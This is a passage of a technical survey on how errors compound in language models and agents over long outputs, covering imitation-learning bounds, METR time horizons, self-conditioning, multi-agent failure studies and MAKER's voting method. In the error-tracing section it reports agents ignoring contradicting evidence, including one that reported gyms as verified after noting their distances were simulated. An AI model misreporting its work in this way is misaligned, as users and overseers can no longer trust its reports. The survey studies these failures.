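Linear growth requires an error rate measured in the situations the learner itself gets into, and an expert that can recover quickly from a mistake. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is at most u · e · T, where e is now this error rate and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant, and with u = 1 the bound in the example is 0.1. If even the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) illustrates the two cases with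 small worlds called LOOP, where the expert loses at most one step to a mistake, and CLIFF, where a fall lasts until the end of the run.

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger to lower the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. But according to *Of Moments and Matching*, errors in a single state can still cause a performance loss proportional to T² when recovery is impossible, even with strong feedback from the expert.

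### A bound that does not grow with length

Both LeCun's formula and the quadratic bound hold e fixed while the text gets longer. In practice e depends on training, and longer training texts contain more tokens to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore start from the amount of training data. They measure error with the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole texts,

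D²(P, Q) = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

where x runs over all whole texts. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 2 if they have no text in common. P and Q never differ by more than D in the probability they give to an event.

Suppose there are M candidate models, one of which is the true distribution. Training picks the one with the lowest log loss, the usual objective for language models, on n training texts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model satisfies

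D² ≤ 2 · log(M/δ) / n

The bound does not depend on the length of the texts. With a million candidates, 10,000 training texts and δ = 1%, D² is at most 0.0037 and D is at most 0.061. If the true distribution breaks a rule in 1% of its texts, the learned model breaks it in at most about 7%.

The result doesn't depend on text length because of the chain rule. The log loss of a text is the sum of −log of each token's probability, which equals −log of the probability of the whole text. Training token by token therefore picks the model that makes the training texts most probable as wholes, and the proof treats each text as one sample, however long it is.

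For a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same situation, the result also gives a rate per token. Foster and colleagues show that the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run is at most 4D², or 1.5% in the example. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because both face the same situations until they first disagree. Spread over 100 tokens, 1.5% is an average of 0.015% per token, and over 10,000 tokens it is 0.00015%. The error rate per token falls in inverse proportion to the length of the training texts, which is incompatible with a constant e.

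The log loss is important here. Foster and colleagues note that the older quadratic analysis is tight for a learner that instead minimises the number of wrong actions on the training data.

The bound has several other conditions:

- All positions must share their parameters, as they do in transformers, the usual design for language models. With separate parameters for each position, log M itself grows with length.
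- The score must be for the whole text, on a fixed scale. If each token earns a reward of its own, the total at stake grows with length, and so does the possible loss.
- The texts must be as long as the training texts. The bound does not cover a model that writes far longer ones.

For large models, the bound may also be too loose to use. If every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a candidate, log M is about 11 billion, so D is below 1 only with more than 20 billion training texts. The bound is more useful for showing how the error depends on length than for estimating how large the error is. Foster and colleagues found the predicted pattern with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the learner's shortfall stayed level or shrank slightly as the horizon grew. In simplified tests of text generation, performance was largely independent of length, though the results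 were less clear-cut.

### When no candidate is exactly right

The most doubtful condition is that one of the candidates is the true distribution. No model matches all the text on the internet exactly. If factoring is hard, the example of a product followed by its prime factors lies beyond every efficient model that writes from left to right without hidden text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close the learned model then comes to the best candidate. They look for guarantees of the form

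D²(learned, true) ≤ C · D²(best candidate, true) + a term that vanishes with more data

If C is a constant, length does not amplify the error. For ordinary next-token training, however, C can grow in proportion to the horizon H. Even with unlimited data, if the best candidate is at squared distance ε², the learned model can end up at a squared distance of order ε²H, capped at a constant.

A choice between two models shows how this can happen. Suppose 99.9% of training texts are ordinary and 0.1% are odd. Model A writes ordinary texts perfectly but gives each token of an odd text a tenth of its true probability. Model B is right about odd texts but gives the correct opening word of an ordinary text a probability of only 13.5%.

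Model B's mistake adds about 2 nats to the average log loss, regardless of text length. Model A's mistake adds 2.3 nats per token of an odd text. Averaged over all texts, that is 0.23 nats for texts of 100 tokens and 2.3 nats for texts of 1,000. Training therefore favors A for the short texts and B for the long ones, even though B opens 86% of ordinary texts with the wrong word.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that C is at most of order H · log W / δ if no candidate gives any token less than 1/W of its true probability. Training on several separate parts of the data and then selecting among the results removes the factor 1/δ.

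Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that sums a loss over tokens, as next-token training does, can in general guarantee a squared distance better than order H times the best possible. Their proof uses a class of models with separate parameters for each position, where any method that fits the positions one after another reaches this factor on average. But the best possible squared distance in this construction is 2⁻ᴴ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for H = 100, so even a hundredfold increase is negligible. The theorem is therefore not evidence that long texts go wrong in practice.

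With unlimited computation, C can be a constant. The ρ-estimator achieves this by comparing candidates in pairs. For each training text, it takes the ratio of the probabilities the two candidates give to the whole text and passes it through a function bounded between −1 and 1. In the example, an odd text of 1,000 tokens counts at most 1 against model A, instead of about 2,300 nats, so the estimator selects A at every length.

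The ρ-estimator has to find, for each candidate, the rival that makes it look worst, and this search is impractical for large networks. Efficient methods probably cannot match it, because under a standard cryptographic assumption, C must grow faster than any power of log H for every efficient method, even for a simple class of models that are linear in fixed features. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient method can still bring C down to about H/K for any constant K by using more computation.

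### Do only a few tokens matter?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that most tokens are nearly risk-free. In their model, a text of n tokens has k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, with a relatively high error rate. The other tokens follow from grammar and context:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When per-token error rates are small, the probability of success depends almost entirely on their sum, so unequal rates alone do not improve it. For example, suppose 20 key tokens each have an error rate of 0.01 and the other 980 each have a rate of 0.00001. The formula gives 0.99²⁰ · 0.99999⁹⁸⁰, or 81%. Applying the average error rate, about 0.00021, to all 1,000 tokens also gives 81%.

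Relief comes only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. With the same two error rates, the chance of a correct text is as follows:

| Growth of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length (20, 200, 2,000) | 81% | 12% | almost 0 |
| As the square root of length (20, 63, 200) | 81% | 48% | 5% |
| As the logarithm of length (20, 27, 33) | 81% | 69% | 26% |
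| None (always 20) | 81% | 74% | 30% |

Success keeps falling even in the last row, because 100,000 low-risk tokens together carry a substantial risk. Reliability levels off only if the error rate of the ordinary tokens also falls towards zero fast enough. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that this happens as context accumulates.

The claim that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text is a hypothesis, and some of its proponents' evidence points the other way. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and they describe the share of key tokens as stable. If the share is stable, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length. At 9%, a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens, and an error rate of 0.01 on just those tokens leaves a 40% chance of success.

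Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a method that compresses the context by 99% while losing less than 1.5% in accuracy. This suggests that a model can often read a long text through a short summary, but it does not show that writing a long text involves few risky choices. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

### Short-range and long-range dependence

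How far an error spreads may depend on how the tokens of a text are related. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) describes these relations with a dependency kernel, a table with one entry for each pair of positions. Each entry is the conditional mutual information between the two tokens, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other when the prompt and all the other tokens are already known. In a banded kernel, only pairs of nearby positions have entries above zero. Majumdar expects code to be roughly banded, because most of its constraints are local, and poetry to be dense, because rhyme, tone and theme link distant lines.

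Majumdar then bounds the chance that a text of L tokens stays within a set tolerance of the target:

P(acceptable) ≤ γ(L) · e^(−εL)

Here ε is the smallest chance, at any step, that the next token alone breaks the tolerance. The factor γ(L) is at most 1, and it shrinks as earlier errors leave less room for new ones. The bound requires that ε stay above zero and that later tokens never undo an error, but it does not require errors to be independent. Under these assumptions, exponential decay follows for every kind of text, as in the strong form of LeCun's argument. Whether ε stays above zero on long outputs is an empirical question, and measured error rates of agents provide some evidence.

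The kernel affects only γ(L). If the damage from earlier errors is proportional to the kernel entries that link them to the current token, Majumdar shows that γ(L) is at most 2 · exp(−c₂L) for a dense kernel and at least exp(−c₁L) for a banded one, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Majumdar concludes that code is more robust to errors than poetry.

The theorem does not exclude exponential decay for code, because its lower bound for banded kernels itself falls exponentially. Every kernel has a lower bound of this kind, since γ(L) is by definition at least exp(−L/2). Showing that code does better would require comparing the constants for the two cases, which the theorem does not do.

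The evidence that dependence between tokens in code is banded is also limited. Majumdar estimated this dependence on five public datasets. The two programming datasets and the one mathematics dataset showed mostly short-range dependence, while news articles and creative writing showed weaker dependence spread over all distances. But these estimates cover only 32 tokens and do not control for the tokens in between. A function call can depend on a definition hundreds of lines earlier, and Majumdar allows for such links by including scattered entries far from the diagonal.

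Dependence also determines how well a checker can repair a text during generation. Majumdar considers an ideal checker that inspects the prefix from time to time and corrects it if it is faulty, so that an error does damage only until the next inspection. This is realistic for a type error in code, which a program can often detect within a few lines, but much less so for a poem, where the effect of a word may depend on lines the model has not yet written.

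## Error rates measured over long agent trajectories

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ assumes that a model errs at the same rate at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this assumption with a task so simple that only its length makes it hard. They found that accuracy per step falls over a run, partly because many models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes.

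### A task that tests only execution

An agent can fail a long task because it plans badly, lacks some knowledge, or slips while carrying out a good plan. To isolate slips, Sinha and colleagues gave each model the knowledge it needed in a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. They also supplied the plan by naming a word on each turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

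Each turn was scored on whether the model correctly added the new number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the total is 20 and the next number is 7, an answer of 28 is a mistake. If the number after that is −3, an answer of 25 is correct, because 28 − 3 = 25.

The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, more than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half the runs to contain one. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first turn adds a number to zero, which tests only the lookup.

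Sinha and colleagues use the arithmetic behind LeCun's argument to make the opposite point, that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If accuracy is constant and any mistake is fatal, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times as long, though it would barely show up in a test of single steps. In their experiment, larger models kept a correct running total for many more turns than smaller ones, although most of the models started out almost equally accurate.

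### Separating past errors from long context

Accuracy falls during a run, perhaps because a long conversation is harder to process whatever it contains, or perhaps because the mistakes in it lead to further mistakes. Researchers cannot separate these effects using ordinary runs, because longer conversations usually contain more mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues therefore filled the earlier turns with artificial answers, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Because every history had the same number of turns, differences in accuracy show the effect of the mistakes.

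Even with no mistakes in the history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

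Larger models stayed more accurate over long trajectories, but size did not reduce the effect of earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Self-conditioning cannot cause the first mistake in a run, because the history contains no mistakes until then, so it does not change the chance of a flawless run. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns when it has made no earlier mistakes and on 5% after its first. Over 100 turns, 37% of its runs are flawless, the same as with a constant 1% error rate, but the average number of mistakes per run rises from 1 to about 2.5. The effect matters most when an agent could still recover from a mistake, or when each further mistake does more damage. It is an example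 of the problem that Ross and Bagnell described in imitation learning, where one mistake leads to situations in which the learner is less reliable.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant). Nobody altered the histories in these runs, so an agent may have repeated a mistake simply because the task was too hard for it.

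### What reasoning models changed

With reasoning switched on, so that they wrote out their working before answering, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text, and the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may weaken the influence of those turns.

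Some simpler remedies worked less well. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning, but this approach suits tasks that need only the last total. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped Gemma 3 at first, then hurt it because the checks filled its context. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

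Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words a model could look up and add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning | 6 or fewer |

If errors were equally likely at every step and always fatal, GPT-5's result would imply about one error per 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is much easier to specify than most work, so this is weak evidence about GPT-5's error rate on other tasks.

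### Task length and half-lives

For newer models, the best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve for each model that predicts success from task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

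These horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

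The exact figures depend heavily on the human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling rate barely changed in any version of the analysis.

Time horizons can grow from one model to the next even if each model's error rate is constant over a task, as long as newer models have lower rates. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that each agent has a fixed chance of failing for every minute a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Under this assumption, the horizon for 80% success is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimate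 was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People did not fit the pattern as well. They solved about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so with a constant failure rate they would have solved less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they solved more than 20%.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

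P(success) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. The error rate is constant if k = 1, falls during a task if k is smaller, and rises if k is larger. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The two values of k for agents give quite different predictions away from the 50% horizon:

| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
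|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% |

The gap is greatest at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds if k = 1 and about 3 seconds if k = 0.6. The type of curve METR uses fits the data about as well and gives a third estimate, so Ord regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

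### A falling rate that may not be real

As Ord pointed out in 2025, the evidence for a falling error rate is flawed because the curve averages over tasks that differ in difficulty. Such an average can seem to show a falling rate even if the rate is constant within every task.

Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 4 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent solves 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. At four hours it solves half the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 25% overall. A constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour result predicts only 4%. The agent's failure rate appears to fall on longer tasks because nearly all its successes there are on easy ones.

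*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual success curves cannot rule out an error rate that rises within tasks, however precisely the curves are measured. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If each task has its own constant error rate, an agent is exactly as likely to solve a one-hour task twice in a row as to solve a two-hour task of the same kind once. For example, if it solves the one-hour task 60% of the time, both probabilities are 36%. If the error rate instead falls within tasks, two successes are as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long, and if it rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

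Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. Comparisons between separate batches of runs pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older release, including o3 and GPT-5. In the newer release, they did so for three of the five strong models with enough data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the result disappeared for all ten strong models in that release.

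The test assumes, among other things, that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if these assumptions hold, a rising rate could mean that long tasks are harder per minute rather than that agents get worse as they go. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths.

The time a task takes a human is also a poor substitute for the number of steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This pattern does not fit a constant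 chance of failure per human minute.

### Runs that are fine or derail

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents. They call the independent compounding of errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They think runs tend either to go well or to fail catastrophically, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

The survey's main example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to the context window filling up. The pattern resembles Miranda's model, in which text that goes off track has a very small chance of getting back on. Because the survey relies largely on one benchmark for this point,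 it cannot show how common the pattern is.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) varied length directly by building tasks from increasing numbers of subtasks. It collected more than 3,100 trajectories across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and the main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success held steady or fell slowly at first, but here too it then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few subtasks on websites and much later with operating systems and databases.

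If the success rate were a constant 90% per subtask, overall success would fall from 90% for one subtask to 81%, 73% and 66% for two, three and four, with each drop smaller than the last. A plateau followed by a drop instead suggests that later subtasks are riskier. Agents may lose track of what they are doing, but the added subtasks also require different numbers of actions and may simply be harder.

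Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute failures mainly to poor planning and forgotten instructions. They had a language model label the causes and compared its labels with one person's on 40 failed runs. Agreement was high (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but two human experts agreed less with each other (0.61), so the categories leave room for judgement.

### Where errors enter and whether agents repair them

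Success rates do not show what happens between the first mistake and the end of a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced this in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error behind the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those (88%) no agent acted on the contradiction. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

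An agent or tool flagged an error in 29 runs, but no response fully removed it. A typical response was a new plan that still contained the false belief, so the problem returned. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have fixed the problem in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the flaw was in the plan or the instructions and would have come back.

These numbers do not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failures and leaves out every run in which an agent noticed a contradiction and fixed the problem. The sample was also not random. A language model did the labelling, with no human check of agreement. In 59% of the runs that already had a human label, the model placed the start of the error within one step of that label. Some failures also had another cause. In about half of the 29 runs from one system, Magentic-One,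 the model provider's content filter stopped the run and the surrounding software printed an answer that no agent had written.

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used a language model to search 1,828 runs of multi-agent systems for local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. The model found at least one such error in 54% of the 258 successful runs and 75% of the 1,570 failed ones. A system can therefore break a requirement that every step be correct and still complete its task.

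Of the 3,044 errors, Huang and colleagues put 1,114 in a catch-all group of trivial issues, such as repeated work. Agents repaired or worked around 72% of the rest, most often when the agent that made the error corrected it or tried another route. The other 28% carried into later steps uncorrected.

The 72% overstates how well agents recover, because the definition excludes any error that alone decided the outcome. The repair rate also does not explain why some runs succeeded, since agents left 34% of nontrivial errors uncorrected in successful runs, compared with 27% in failed runs. Two human reviewers both confirmed 64 of the 73 errors they checked, but they also found 21 that the language model had missed. Most of the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o.

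Huang and colleagues then tested whether correcting these errors matters. They restored a run to the point of an error, either corrected the step or left it alone, and let the run continue. They used 50 failed runs for each of seven combinations of system and benchmark:

| System and benchmark | Failed runs that succeeded with the step unchanged | With the step corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 1% | 47% |
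| MathChat, MMLU | 1% | 42% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8% | 36% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 28% | 51% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus (mathematics) | 42% | 49% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 3% | 8% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 10% | 6% |

Only the first four differences are too large to be easily explained by chance. Errors that seemed harmless alone had evidently contributed to some failures, although Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections and may also have helped solve the problems. Correcting one step made no clear difference on GAIA or in web research, where a run may fail in many other ways.

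### Prohibitions that weaken over a conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that compliance with a prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with a required action stayed at 100%. These figures come from one model, Mistral Large 3, and one prohibition, the use of bullet points.

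Gamage ran 4,416 simulated conversations with 12 models about a fault in a web application. On turn 2, the model read a policy with three things to include in every response and five things to avoid. At a later turn, Gamage asked for a detailed report on the incident and checked it against all eight rules. Mistral Large 3 complied at the following rates, with 30 conversations at each length:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
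|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a fixed word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a fixed phrase | 100% | 93% | 100% |

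Compliance fell a great deal for two of the five prohibitions and mostly held for the other three. Gamage reports results for each rule for only four of the 12 models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10% between turns 5 and 25, Nemotron 120B's varied without a steady trend, and Gemma 4 31B never broke the rule in these conversations. Qwen 3.5 also included the required closing phrase less than half the time at every conversation length. Compliance may therefore depend more on the particular rule and model than on whether the rule forbids or requires something.

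Gamage attributes the decline to the growing amount of text, which competes with the policy for the model's attention. Adding 20 tool descriptions, or about 10,000 tokens, lowered Mistral's compliance with the rule on bullet points at turn 5 from 73% to 50%. But self-conditioning could produce the same decline, because once a model has used bullet points or included the incident number, it sees them in its own earlier responses. Gamage acknowledges this and proposes testing models on histories with no violations, which is how Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects.

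All eight rules concern formatting, and nobody has shown that a rule such as "never reveal a password" weakens at the same rate. The results do show that a compliance rate measured early in a conversation can be much higher than the rate in later turns. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions every few turns or limiting the length of a session. Repetition would keep the rule close to the model's current position in the text, but compliance would still depend on the model. A filter outside the model, by contrast, could check every response for bullet points the same way at turn 25 as at turn 5.

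## A million moves of the Tower of Hanoi: correcting errors at every step

Small errors don't have to add up if the system corrects them at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known demonstration, applying a system called MAKER to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, each depending on the one before. MAKER made every move correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not trained to reason at length before answering.

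The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length, but the rule for choosing a move gets no harder. Meyerson and colleagues report that models writing the whole solution in one reply usually succeed with up to five or six disks, but their success rate drops to zero beyond that. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a ten-disk version with randomly labelled disks and found that the drop fits an accumulation of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning. Voting can correct random errors because they differ from one attempt to the next.

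### One move per call

MAKER makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the program puts both into the next prompt.

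No call includes the earlier replies, so self-conditioning cannot occur. This design also makes error rates easier to measure. Every position before the first mistake belongs to the correct solution, so researchers can estimate the error rate up to that point by sampling positions from that solution.

For each move, the program collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards and replaces replies that are longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. They chose not to repair the formatting because they had noticed that wrongly formatted replies often contain faulty reasoning about the move as well.

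### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Swapping every vote gives a series in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The first series is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever j is. All the series pair up in this way, so the right answer is also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of them eventually wins, which gives

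P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If votes are independent and p is the same at every step, the chance of getting all s steps right is

P(all correct) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For p = 0.99 and the 20-disk puzzle, the formulas give:

| Required lead k | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost 0 |
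| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising k by one makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the system can take about 99 times as many steps at the same overall risk. By the union bound, the chance of any error is at most s · ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. This is below δ if

k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required lead k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of success with p = 0.99, k is 4 for a million steps, 6 for a billion and 7 for a trillion. For any fixed k, the chance of success still decays exponentially with the number of steps, as LeCun argued, but a slightly larger k offsets the decay.

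The number of votes per step is also moderate if p is high. Each vote adds 2p − 1 to the right answer's lead on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, or 4.1 for p = 0.99 and k = 4. The same target of 95% over a million steps requires a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per step for p = 0.6, and a lead of 421 and about 21,000 votes per step for p = 0.51.

Voting costs far more when each call returns many moves, because two replies count as the same vote only if they match exactly. At p = 0.99, a reply with 100 moves is entirely correct about once in 2.7 attempts, and a reply with 1,000 moves about once in 23,000. The wrong replies mostly differ from one another, so the right answer can still win, but at 1,000 moves nearly every vote goes to a wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows in proportion to p⁻ᵐ for m moves per call. They assume that p does not depend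 on m, which favours long replies, since accuracy per step tends to fall as the context grows.

### Measuring the error rate and running the puzzle

To choose a model and a value for k, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random moves for which they knew the right answer. Error rates per move changed little as the number of disks grew. Small models did about as well as more expensive reasoning models, and gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary ones. At its measured error rate, k = 3 was the smallest lead that gave at least a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. By the formula, reaching that chance with k = 3 requires an error rate of at most about 0.36% per move.

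They also ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on a random sample of 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This is good evidence that most errors were independent, but it cannot rule out a few moves on which the model always fails. If there were ten such moves among the million, a sample of this size would miss all of them about nine times in ten.

In the full run, three votes settled most moves, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially with each round. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds because the model sometimes misread the prompt, which lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong sample replies, it read one list from the wrong end and took disk 14 for the top disk, when the top disk was disk 2. The right answer won, and extra votes drawn afterwards increased its lead. But if each vote had a 60% chance of going to the right answer and otherwise went to a single wrong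 one, the first answer to lead by 3 would have been right only 77% of the time.

Both wrong answers at move 10,241 left a larger disk on top of a smaller one. MAKER's format check confirms only that each of the 20 disks appears exactly once, but a short program that checked the order of the disks would have rejected both answers without a vote.

Other moves also showed correlated errors. If every move had the same error rate and errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more such moves when they accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting. Red-flagging, which discards those replies instead, reduced the number. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error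 rate much, so discarding them helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which both votes were wrong.

### A few hard steps

When there is only one rival answer and p is below one half, voting makes the right answer less likely to win. With p = 0.4, it wins 40% of the time without voting, 23% with a required lead of 3 and 2% with a required lead of 10. One step like this is enough to ruin a run, however reliable the other million steps are, but it has almost no effect on the average error rate. With several rivals, voting can still help when p is below one half, as long as no single wrong answer is more likely than the right one. For example, an answer with a 40% chance would usually beat three rivals with 20% each.

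Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places along a line. They supplied the strategy and made one call per move, as in MAKER. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move. On Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero for most moves but above 50% for a few of them once n reached 12. Over 50 runs at each size, o4-mini solved the puzzle at these rates:

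| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting (k = 3) | LEAD |
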